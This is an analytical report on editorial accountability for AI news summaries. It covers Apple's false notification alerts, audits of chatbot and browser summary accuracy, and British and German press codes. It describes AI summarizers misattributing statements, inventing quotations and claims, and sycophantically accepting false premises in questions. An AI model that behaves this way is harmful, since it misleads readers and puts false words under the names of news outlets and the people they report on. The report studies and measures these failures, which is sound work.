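# Editorial accountability for AI-generated summaries of news

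## What AI news summaries are and how they came to be judged by press standards

An AI news summary is a short text that a language model writes from one or more news reports. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Phones, search engines, browsers and chatbots now show these summaries to people who may never open the original reports, and some news organisations publish them on their own pages. The argument over whether press standards should apply to this text grew quickly in December 2024, when an iPhone feature made BBC News appear to report that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had shot himself. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had never reported that he had.

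### The Apple notification case

The feature is part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI tools for its newer devices. It condenses phone alerts that are long or pile up so that the owner can, as Apple puts it, "scan them for key details". Apple began releasing the tools in the UK on 11 December 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*, and the false alert appeared the same week. A screenshot in BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* shows three items under the BBC's name. The false one, "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", came first, followed by accurate items about Syria and South Korea. All three were in the same type, so a reader had no cue to doubt the first more than the others.

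The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment publicly. A BBC spokesperson said audiences had to be able to trust "any information or journalism published in our name", including notifications.

The New York Times had the same problem. On 21 November the feature had combined three of the newspaper's alerts into one, and the first part read "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had actually reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the investigative site ProPublica, posted the screenshot; BBC News could not verify it independently, and the New York Times declined to comment. In early January 2025, two more false alerts appeared under the BBC's name. One announced, hours before the final began, that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship. The other announced that the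 tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, but the story was about a Brazilian player.

Littler did go on to win that final, so the alert's claim was true by the end of the evening, but the BBC had not reported it when the alert went out. His case separates two faults that the Mangione alert combined: a false statement about the world, and misattribution, which means presenting a statement as coming from a person or outlet that did not make it. A summary can therefore be unfair to a news organisation even when its facts turn out to be right.

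Reporters Without Borders, a group that campaigns for press freedom, had already asked Apple to remove the feature. It called the technology "too immature to produce reliable information" and argued, as quoted by Silicon UK, that it "should not be allowed on the market" for such uses. The group was using the language of product safety, and it asked for more than the BBC, which had asked Apple to fix the problem.

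Apple first responded in early January by announcing a software update that would make clearer when the text on the screen was a summary by Apple Intelligence. Critics found this inadequate. TidBITS (2025), a long-running newsletter for Apple users, pointed out that apps could not opt out of having their alerts summarized, and backed the writer Jason Snell's call for Apple to let them. It argued that Apple should not "put words in the mouths of others". A clearer label does not answer that objection, because the summary still carries the name of an outlet that did not write it and could not refuse it.

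MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that within days Apple went further, switching off summaries for all apps in the "News and Entertainment" category in the next version of the iPhone software. Apple promised to restore them in a later update. For the remaining apps, it put summaries in italics and added a warning to the settings screen that the feature was still in beta testing and could make errors.

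The summaries came back after about eight months. AppleInsider spotted them in a test version of iOS 26, and Apple released the finished software on 15 September 2025. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, the phone's owner now chooses during set-up whether to turn on summaries for news and entertainment apps. Anyone who does so sees a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." No other category of app carries such a warning. Each summarized news alert also has a footer naming Apple Intelligence as its author, and the owner can report a bad summary to Apple. None of these changes lets a news organisation opt out, as TidBITS wanted. The warning also leaves readers to check that a headline matches the story, which is an editor's job at a newspaper.

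It is hard to tell whether the summaries themselves improved. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* offers anecdotal evidence that they did. Its writer used to notice about one inaccurate summary a week across all his apps but could recall none since the feature returned, and a month after the release he had found no public complaints. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*, a German report on the test version, was less favourable and described results ranging from funny to confusing. Apple has explained little about what it changed. The lack of scandal is some evidence of improvement, but such errors become public only when a reader both recognises the mistake and posts a picture of it.

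### Why press standards came into it

AI summaries had already gone wrong in public in May 2024, when Google's search summaries included advice to use "non-toxic glue" to make cheese stick to pizza. Google dismissed such answers as "isolated examples". The episode embarrassed Google, but the advice did not appear under a newspaper's name, and few people asked what an editor would have done about it.

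The Mangione alert looked like a headline and carried the name of an organisation that has rules about headlines. Those rules usually take the form of a press code, a written set of editorial duties that publishers agree to follow on matters such as accuracy and corrections. A press council, usually set up by the industry itself, rules on complaints under such a code. The UK's Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) and Germany's Presserat both do this.

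Neither the rules nor the bodies fit the Apple case well. Press councils have authority only over publishers that accept it, and Apple, a technology company, had not. Even the BBC is outside IPSO. Its own editorial guidelines and the broadcasting regulator Ofcom govern its journalism. Critics who judged the alert by press standards were therefore arguing by analogy. They thought Apple should meet a publisher's obligations because it had done something publishers do, under a publisher's name. Apple responded as software companies usually do, with a beta warning, an update and a button for reporting faults.

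The analogy with the press is strong for attribution, the duty not to put false words under someone else's name. It is weaker for duties that assume a newsroom, such as having an editor read the text before it is published. How far the analogy applies depends a good deal on how the text is produced.

### How a summary comes about

In this report, an AI summarizer is any product that uses a language model to condense news reports or answer questions from them. The provider is the company that offers the product to the public, and the source outlet is the news organisation whose reporting the product uses. In the Mangione case, the provider was Apple and the source outlet was the BBC.

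Many AI summarizers begin with retrieval, in which the system searches for documents and selects the ones it will write from. Notification summaries skip this step because the alerts are already on the phone. For a chatbot answer, retrieval can matter as much as the writing, because a faithful summary of an outdated or unreliable article still misinforms the reader.

The model then writes the summary. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and many products choose randomly among the likely words, in proportion to those probabilities. Because of this process, called sampling, the same article can yield different summaries for different readers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model condensing the New York Times alert had a 95% chance of producing "arrest warrant for Netanyahu" and a 5% chance of producing "Netanyahu arrested". About five in every hundred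 readers would get the false version, and an editor who tested the system once would probably see nothing wrong.

The programmer Simon Willison understood Apple's summaries to come from a small Apple model that runs on the phone. If so, the finished sentence first exists on the reader's device, and nobody at Apple or the BBC can read it beforehand. Willison (2024) concluded that it is irresponsible to have a language model summarize headlines without human review. He wanted what newsrooms would call pre-publication review, in which a responsible person checks the exact text before any reader sees it.

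### Where readers meet AI summaries

Readers come across AI news summaries in four kinds of technology product and, increasingly, on news sites. These arrangements differ in ways that affect who is to blame for errors.

| Where the summary appears | Who chooses the source | Who writes the text | Whose name the reader sees | Does a person read it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone notification | The outlet sends the alerts; the reader has installed its app | The phone company's model | The outlet's, with a mark or footer from the phone company | No |
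| AI overview in a search engine | The search engine | The search company's model | The search company's, with links to outlets | No |
| Browser summary | The reader, by opening an article | A model that the browser company supplies | The browser's or its assistant's, next to the outlet's page | No |
| Chatbot answer | Usually the chatbot's retrieval system; sometimes the reader, by supplying a link | The chatbot company's model | The chatbot's, often with outlets cited or named in the text | No |
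| Summary on a news site | The newsroom | A model that the newsroom has licensed or built | The outlet's | Often an editor, depending on the newsroom's policy |

Notifications are the clearest case of an AI summary appearing under a news outlet's identity. Readers see the outlet's name and icon first, and notice the AI provider's role in the text only afterward, if at all.

An AI overview is the generated answer that a search engine shows above or among its links. The provider is more or less speaking for itself, but it also chooses which outlets the answer draws on. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google disables its AI Overviews for certain news searches, particularly on breaking or developing stories, and shows a row of original reports instead. In the UK, a search for the latest on the Iran war produced no overview, but more contextual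 questions about the war produced one. Like Apple's suspension, this reflects an editorial judgement that some kinds of news are poorly suited to generated text, even if engineers implement it as a filter.

With a browser summary, the reader opens an article and asks the browser to condense it. Apple's Safari, Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge all offer some version of this, and iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026) list Safari among the apps that gained new Apple Intelligence features in September 2026. Of all the products, this one makes errors easiest to catch, since the original is already open and there is no doubt which article the summary is supposed to match. (Of course, a reader who wanted to read the original would probably not have asked for a summary.)

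Chatbots make the choice of source least visible. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put news queries to four AI tools and recorded which outlets they used. IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* reports that ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its responses, the Telegraph in 4% and the Daily Mail in none. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini used the BBC, which IPPR attributes partly to unclear rules about how AI companies may use journalism. Chatbots therefore select news outlets as well as summarizing them, and no named editor takes responsibility for the selection. A chatbot answer can also combine several reports, leaving no single article to check it against.

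Accountability is simpler when a newsroom publishes its own AI summaries. The newsroom picks the article, can require an editor to read the summary, and publishes it under its own name on its own page. An outlet bound by a press code therefore has no obvious reason to treat the summary as someone else's work.

### How many people get news this way

Far more people come across AI summaries than seek them out. In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults in late August 2026, 77% said they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier, but cautions that part of the increase may be people noticing them more. A smaller share read them. In a February 2026 survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans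 say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% said they ever do.

Chatbots have a much smaller news audience. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Another 65% never do, and only 1% prefer to get news that way. Of those who ever use chatbots for news, 57% said they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes, though this figure reflects users' impressions rather than a measured error rate.

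International figures look similar. The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveys news habits in 48 markets every year, and its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7%. The UK had the lowest figure of any market, at 4%. In the youngest group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. Among these users, 34% have chatbots summarize news for them and 42% ask follow-up questions.

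Survey findings for the United States seem to conflict. Press Gazette notes that the Reuters Institute found no rise there in the use of chatbots for news, while Pew's figure rose by more than half. I expect most of the gap comes from the questions, since "at least sometimes" includes people who did not use a chatbot for news in the past week. Timing may also matter, because the Reuters Institute was already polling in January 2026, seven months before Pew.

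A separate Reuters Institute survey in nine countries covers both deliberate and accidental use. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) reports that 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with AI-generated search answers in the previous week, and that 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. In the six countries with earlier data, 9% used AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

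The large search figures cover summaries on every subject, including recipes and tax rules, and Google keeps most hard news out of its overviews. The figures are therefore an upper limit on exposure to news summaries in search, though the true number is probably still large. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true. An error in an AI overview may thus reach people while they are trying to verify something. These figures all exclude notification summaries, the kind that started the dispute.

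The gap between 77% and 15% also matters for responsibility. A provider can argue that someone who opens a chatbot and asks for the news has accepted some risk of error. That argument is much weaker for someone who used a search engine and found a generated answer above the links.

### What is in dispute

Three questions follow from the Apple case, and they apply to every product in the table.

A press council and a court may differ on who is responsible for a false summary, because a press council looks to the publisher and a court may look to whoever produced the words. Apple's software wrote the sentence about Mangione, but it appeared under the BBC's name. Under the 2025 terms, Apple can also argue that the reader chose to switch the feature on and saw a warning.

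The BBC had nothing to correct, because its own report was accurate. Apple could change its software, but that would not tell the people who saw the alert that it was false. Press codes commonly call for due prominence, meaning that a correction should be as noticeable as the seriousness of the error warrants. It is unclear what that would require for an alert that has already disappeared from a phone's screen.

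It is unclear whether generated text can meet publication norms. Those norms developed for fixed text that an editor can read before publication and change afterwards, and that every reader sees in the same form. A provider could restore some of these conditions, for instance by generating one summary per article, having a person approve it and sending that version to everyone. This would take money and time, and it would rule out answers tailored to each reader, which are a large part of why people use chatbots for news.

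## How summaries misstate news reports, and how often

Screenshots like the one of the Mangione alert show that AI summarizers make mistakes, but not how often. Measuring that requires checking each of a large number of outputs. Three teams have done this since 2025, and at first sight their results conflict.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, journalists judged chatbots' answers to questions about the news and found a significant issue in 45% of them. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about same-day news, and four got more than 90% right. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) checked web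 browsers' summaries of articles already open on the screen and found them broadly accurate. The teams counted different things as errors.

### Where errors enter

A chatbot usually begins by retrieving sources, and it can make mistakes at that stage. When testers for the EBU and BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. The bird flu error is plainly one of retrieval, since the trial was news when the BBC reported it. The cause of the papal error is less certain, because a model can also answer from its training data.

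An article can be the wrong source for reasons other than its age. A BBC Hindi report put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors. When Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots about it, the chatbots answered from English-language shipping reports, which gave 10–12%. The researchers call an answer "smart wrong" when it matches the document the chatbot found but that document is the wrong one. Satire causes a similar problem. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini drew on a comedy segment and presented the jokes as Radio France's reporting.

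A model can also produce a false report by combining several accurate ones. Copilot combined Musk's departure as an adviser to President Trump with the row over the alleged salute in a way that suggested the row had caused the departure. It attributed this to the German broadcaster ZDF, but the ZDF page it cited was a photo gallery. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling the US tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and several outlets had paraphrased him as denouncing a "stupid" trade war. Radio-Canada's reviewer thought the quotation probably came from those paraphrases.

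The most common error when shortening a news report is misattribution. Xia and colleagues describe the typical case, in which an article reports that A said one thing and B said another, and the summary says that A and B said both. In one article about planned immigration raids in Chicago, a single rights advocate gave the figure of 200 agents and the pre-dawn timing, while local officials said only that they expected raids in several cities. The summary credited the details to "rights advocates and local officials". Shortening also removes qualifiers. An article said that Trump had made few attempts to reconcile with his Republican rival Nikki Haley, and the summary said that he had made none.

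Such slips can be serious for the people named. After a court quashed Peter Sullivan's murder conviction, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation "following his exoneration". This implied that the force had waited for the court's decision, but the BBC article ChatGPT cited said the police had begun the new investigation while the appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who reviewed the answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and said it would lead to an editorial complaint.

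Summaries sometimes attribute to a news outlet statements that it only reported. Copilot attributed a finding about climate change and the Los Angeles fires to "an analysis by ZDFheute", but the finding came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister. SVT had reported other people's criticism, and the difference is important because SVT has a duty to be impartial.

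Models also add material that the article does not contain. Much of it is harmless, as when one browser summary described the Sensex and Nifty share indexes as Indian, which the article had not mentioned. Another summary said that Trump had refused to name the date or target cities of the immigration raids because of security concerns, but the article gave no reason for his refusal. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity's "Key Quotes" section included a reworded statement from a union leader and a statement attributed to the city council that the BBC could not find anywhere.

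Finally, errors can come from the reader's question. Suzgun and colleagues took real news events, changed one detail, and asked chatbots about the altered version. One BBC article described nine people who had died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked who the six survivors were. One answer option repeated the article's description of the dead, "Six friends (including a pair of sisters) and three mountain guides". A chatbot that only matched the wording would choose it, even though it lists nine people. In a toolkit published alongside their audit, the EBU and BBC classify this kind of compliance with a false premise as "sycophancy".

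Making chatbots more sceptical would not fully solve the problem, because they sometimes reject true premises too. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that this was "a misconception" and suggested the user might be thinking of science fiction films. Two astronauts had recently spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

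### Chatbots that answer questions about the news

The EBU and BBC audit is the largest in which journalists did the judging. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The organisers based the questions on real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not choose them to cause errors. Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test.

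Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing, which here meant adding a point of view that the source did not express. For each criterion, they rated an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. The EBU's web page for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives a total of more than 3,000 answers because some broadcasters also asked their own questions about local news, but the main percentages come from the 30 shared questions.

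Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. These included links to pages that did not contain the claim, links that did not exist, and answers with no source. Significant accuracy issues appeared in 20% of answers, and significant issues with missing context in 14%.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Accuracy issues were about equally common in all four, at between 18% and 22% of answers. Nearly all of the gap came from sourcing, where Gemini had significant issues in 72% of answers and no other chatbot exceeded 24%. More than half of Gemini's answers contained a phrase such as "according to CBC News" followed by a link to a different outlet or by no link.

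The EBU and BBC suspect that they may have encouraged this by asking for a particular broadcaster's material, with Gemini adding the broadcaster's name but not the source. Few ordinary users make such a request, so the 76% may overstate how often they would meet the problem, but it is still misattribution. Nor was the problem confined to Gemini. Of all the answers that referred to the participating broadcaster's content, 15% had a significant inaccuracy. In one case, Perplexity found nothing about Musk's salute on the Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, "according to 1tv.ge", he had not made one.

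In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University reported on a test of eight AI search tools. It gave them extracts from news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, outlet, date and link. The tools got more than 60% of the answers wrong. The EBU and BBC later found that weak sourcing also affected answers to the kinds of questions people really ask.

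Some topics were much harder than others. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The organisers had to choose the questions well in advance, so few covered developing stories. Results would probably have been worse for breaking news.

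An earlier, smaller study, which the BBC carried out alone and published in February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers from December 2024. People sometimes quote that figure as the audit's result, as Suzgun and colleagues do in an appendix. Among the BBC's answers in the two studies, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. The comparison is rough because the questions changed and the BBC moved from paid versions of some chatbots to free ones.

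Another round of the audit would show whether the improvement has continued. The EBU said in its press release for the audit, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was seeking options to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second round seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The best evidence on newer chatbots comes from Suzgun and colleagues, who used a very different test. For two weeks in February 2026, they collected each day's leading articles from six BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used the model Gemini 3 Flash to turn these articles into 2,100 five-option questions about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Six chatbots answered every question with web search on, usually within a day of the article's publication.

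Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash's first place deserves some caution because that model wrote the questions. The scores are still impressive overall, since the best systems in 2022 scored about 60% on an earlier and easier test of this kind.

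On one day in April, the researchers asked the chatbots the same questions with and without the five answer options. Accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when the chatbots had to produce the answer themselves. The best ones lost 11 to 13 percentage points and GPT-4o mini lost 22. The lower figures are the better guide for readers, who type questions into a chatbot without listing possible answers.

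Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches tended to turn up English pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap comes from the test. BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which are hard to find in any language, and the researchers sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have biased the results towards English.

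Retrieval was the main weakness in the other languages too. The researchers had three models sort 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% the chatbot had failed to find anything relevant, and in another 33% it had found a related article with different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right article. All three models agreed on the cause in just over half of the cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but retrieval would still be the main cause even if many errors were misclassified.

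Questions with false premises lowered scores the most. Four chatbots that scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions scored between 19% and 70% on 100 altered ones. GPT-5 did worst, with a score close to random guessing, and accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Noticing the falsehood and recovering the truth were somewhat separate skills. Claude 4.5 Sonnet spotted 78% of the false premises but gave the right answer only 46% of the time, while Grok 4 spotted 59% and scored 70%. A warning that something is wrong with the question is useful to a reader even if the answer is wrong. The questions were in English only and designed to mislead, and people who misremember a story will not usually do so in ways this misleading, so the drop is better evidence of a weakness than of an everyday error rate.

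### Browsers that summarize an open article

Browser summaries avoid the retrieval problem almost entirely, because the reader has already chosen the article. Xia and colleagues sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 US outlets, ranging from MSNBC to Fox News. In February and March 2026, they opened each article in Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and Perplexity's Comet and asked for the browser's standard summary. All three browsers produced usable summaries for 13,777 articles, giving 41,331 summaries in total.

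The model GPT-5.5 then split each summary into sentences and compared each sentence with the article. It marked a sentence as supported if the article confirmed every claim in it, contradicted if the article conflicted with at least one claim, and unverifiable if it contained at least one claim that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. On average, 82.8% of a summary's sentences were supported, 2.5% were contradicted and 14.7% were unverifiable.

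| Browser | Supported sentences | Contradicted sentences | Unverifiable sentences | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

The political leaning of the outlet made almost no difference to these figures, and the topic made little.

To find the reasons for the verdicts, a researcher checked 880 sentences from 90 summaries by hand and found 163 that the article contradicted or did not confirm. Attribution errors were the largest group, with 51 sentences, and accounted for 11 of the 19 contradictions. Among the milder cases, 19 sentences added true background, and another 19 used information from elsewhere on the page, such as the title of a video. One sentence marked "contradicted" had corrected a mistake in the article. The most serious cases were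 nine sentences containing claims that the researcher judged to be made up. An "unverifiable" sentence is therefore not necessarily false, although an editor would still want to know where the extra material came from.

Two features of the study's design probably make the browsers look more accurate than they are. The articles were at least seven months old when the browsers summarized them, so the models may have learned about some of the events in training, which is impossible with this morning's news. The researchers also discarded summaries of pages that had failed to load because the site was asking visitors to prove they were human. Chrome sometimes produced a plausible summary anyway. The researchers removed 628 of Chrome's summaries for this reason, and seven each from Edge and Comet. Removing them was reasonable in a study of how faithfully browsers summarize what they can read,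 but a user could not have told that Chrome had failed to load the article.

Xia and colleagues also measured changes in tone. Their model classified 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones as less slanted in summary, and about 95% of neutral articles as still neutral. Over half of the articles that expressed anger lost some or all of it. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. All three browsers weakened praise for Republicans more often than criticism of them. The researchers think some of this comes from the articles, since criticism is usually central to a piece and harder to leave out than favourable framing, but they still suspect Edge of some real bias. In a manual check, the model's labels for ideological slant matched a human's 80% of the time, so the broad pattern is more reliable than small differences between browsers.

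A summary can make an article calmer, which many readers would welcome. The benefit to the outlet is less clear, because a neutral summary loses the alarm a columnist meant to raise. A summary can also sharpen an article. An MSNBC piece discussed the idea of sending Americans "dividend" cheques from government savings for 20 paragraphs and quoted both sides, but the summaries opened by saying that the cheques would almost certainly not be sent. Reviewing a summary sentence by sentence will usually miss both kinds of change, since something in the article may support each sentence.

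### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the studies is the unit they counted. The EBU and BBC counted a whole answer as having a significant issue if it had one anywhere. Xia and colleagues counted sentences, so a summary with one unsupported sentence in ten still scored 90%. Averaged over the three browsers, about 74% of their summaries had at least one unsupported sentence. That is close to the 81% of chatbot answers in which journalists found an issue of any kind, though the two percentages do not measure the same faults. The 45% figure for chatbots is a share of answers and the 17% figure for browsers is a share of sentences, so they do not show that browsers are nearly three times as reliable.

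The tasks also differed. A chatbot answering an open question has to find the right article, and Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of errors to that step. A browser that summarizes a page the reader already has open skips this step, an advantage that would remain even if everyone counted errors the same way.

The teams also looked for different faults. Almost a third of the chatbot answers failed on sourcing, which Xia and colleagues had no reason to test. Their sentence-by-sentence check also could not detect omissions. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked Copilot about the recovery of the sunken yacht *Bayesian*, the answer left out the death of a diver, which had seriously delayed the work. Journalists could mark that as missing context. Multiple-choice tests detect even less, since a chatbot gets full credit for the right option whatever else it writes.

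Measured error rates may also depend on who judges the summaries. The journalists in the EBU and BBC audit knew the stories and often assessed the treatment of their own employer's work, which may have made them strict. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Language and the available sources must explain some of that range, but differences between judges probably do too. Model judges are more uniform and much faster. Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take hours, so nobody could have checked 41,331 summaries that way. GPT-5.5 agreed with human labels on 94% of the sentences in the hand-checked sample. However, when two people independently labelled some of the same sentences, they agreed on only 87%, which suggests that the boundary between a fair paraphrase and an unsupported claim is partly subjective.

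Finally, the audit tested products from mid-2025, while the other two teams tested products from early 2026. Some of the improvement in the 2026 results must reflect better models and search, but no team has run the same test on both generations, so the size of that effect is unknown. Providers have since released newer models, so even the 2026 figures are a little out of date.

### From sentences to whole summaries

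Readers see and complain about whole summaries, so the share of summaries with at least one contradicted sentence is more useful than the share of sentences contradicted. Xia and colleagues do not report this figure, but one can estimate it from the 2.5% of sentences that were contradicted.

Take a summary of ten sentences, which is realistic because the hand-checked ones averaged just under ten. If each sentence has a 2.5% chance of being contradicted and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten escape is 0.975 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.78. The chance of at least one contradiction is then

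1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22,

or 22%. An error rate that sounds negligible per sentence affects more than one summary in five.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though. A model that mixes up who is suing whom may repeat the mistake in several sentences, and some articles are more confusing than others. Such clustering concentrates the same number of errors in fewer summaries. If every error were in a summary that was wrong from beginning to end, only 2.5% of summaries would be affected, whereas if no summary had more than one error, 25% would be. The estimate of 22% is close to the top of that range, so the true figure could be a good deal lower but not much higher. The hand-checked sample is consistent with this, since it had 19 contradicted sentences in 90 summaries, which means at most 21% of those summaries had at least one.

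If errors were independent and each summary had ten sentences, every sentence would be supported in 29% of Edge's summaries, 16% of Comet's and 7% of Chrome's. The published figures were 25%, 42% and 12%. Edge's figure is close to the prediction, but Comet's is far higher. Comet's errors could be concentrated in fewer summaries, or its summaries could be shorter. With five sentences instead of ten, independent errors would leave about 40% of Comet's summaries fully supported. The paper does not give the number of sentences per browser, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

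Most of the contradictions were minor, and few would justify a formal complaint. Made-up claims are more worrying. The researcher found nine in the hand-checked sample, each in a different summary. Xia and colleagues correctly emphasise that such claims make up less than 1% of all sentences, but one summary in ten contained one. Because this estimate is based on only nine cases, the true share of summaries could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

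## What press codes require of headlines and summaries

Press codes mostly require publishers to take care. A newspaper that printed a made-up claim in one summary out of ten would soon face complaints, but it would not necessarily lose them all, because a press council considers how an error came about. Two newspapers that print the same false sentence can therefore receive different rulings.

### The duties that bear on a summary

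IPSO enforces the Editors' Code of Practice against the British newspapers, magazines and news sites that belong to it. The wording in the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full* has applied since January 2025. Under Clause 1, on accuracy, the press "must take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information", including "headlines not supported by the text". Publishers must correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence, and apologise where appropriate. They must also distinguish between comment, conjecture and fact. Unlike some other clauses, including those on privacy and suicide, Clause 1 has no public interest exception, so a newspaper cannot defend a false headline by arguing that the subject was important.

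The rule on headlines suits AI summaries because a council can apply it by comparing the summary with the article, without investigating what happened. The premature alert about Luke Littler would have broken the rule even though he went on to win.

Germany's press code, the Deutscher Presserat's *Publizistische Grundsätze (Pressekodex)* (2025), has similar rules. Under section 2, editors must check information before publication with the care that the circumstances require, and must not distort its meaning through editing, a headline or a caption. They must also make rumours and unconfirmed reports recognisable as such. The German rule on headlines is slightly stricter on paper, because the British clause only requires editors to "take care" with them. The difference probably matters little in practice, because an editor can compare a headline with its article in a minute, and one who doesn't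 can hardly claim to have taken care.

Section 3 of the German press code requires an outlet that has published a false report to correct it without delay, on its own initiative, and in a way that lets readers know the earlier version was wrong. The Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Verstöße gegen die Sorgfaltspflicht und den Opferschutz* describes a case in which an outlet reported that a Cologne priest had hired guards to protect his church from climate activists. Two days later, the outlet published a revised version saying the guards were there to protect the activists. The Presserat did not accept this as a correction because the outlet had not told readers that its first version was wrong. An AI summarizer that gives a better answer the next time, without disclosing the earlier error, would fail to meet the same requirement.

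Neither code has a general rule on summaries, but the German one strictly limits how editors shorten readers' letters. They may cut a letter only if they preserve its meaning and the letters page regularly carries a notice that letters may be cut. If the writer forbids cuts, editors must print the whole letter or leave it out, but news organisations had no similar right to refuse Apple's summaries.

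### Showing that someone took care

IPSO's ruling on a Telegraph article shows what happens when a press council asks a newspaper for evidence that it took care. In May 2025 the newspaper's website ran a story about a named couple who earned £345,000 a year but said rising private school fees meant they could not afford five holidays. According to IPSO's *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026), the lead complainant, Ian Fraser, did not believe that the family existed. He traced the photographs to picture agencies, where they dated from 2012 and 2014, and thought it implausible that such a household would object to paying its gardener another £15 a year.

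The Telegraph removed the article after seven hours, before it knew of the complaint, and apologised 24 days after publication. It admitted that it could not verify the details and that staff had failed to carry out checks before publication. It denied speculation that AI had created the story, and IPSO made no finding that AI was involved.

The Telegraph refused to explain how it came to publish the article, citing confidential internal investigations. IPSO's committee held that publishers must be able to show what steps they took, and that the newspaper "had not provided any evidence of adequate pre-publication checks". It called this a serious failure to take care. The committee could confirm only two specific errors, the photographs and the gardener's pay. But because nobody had corroborated the family's existence, it treated the whole article as significantly inaccurate.

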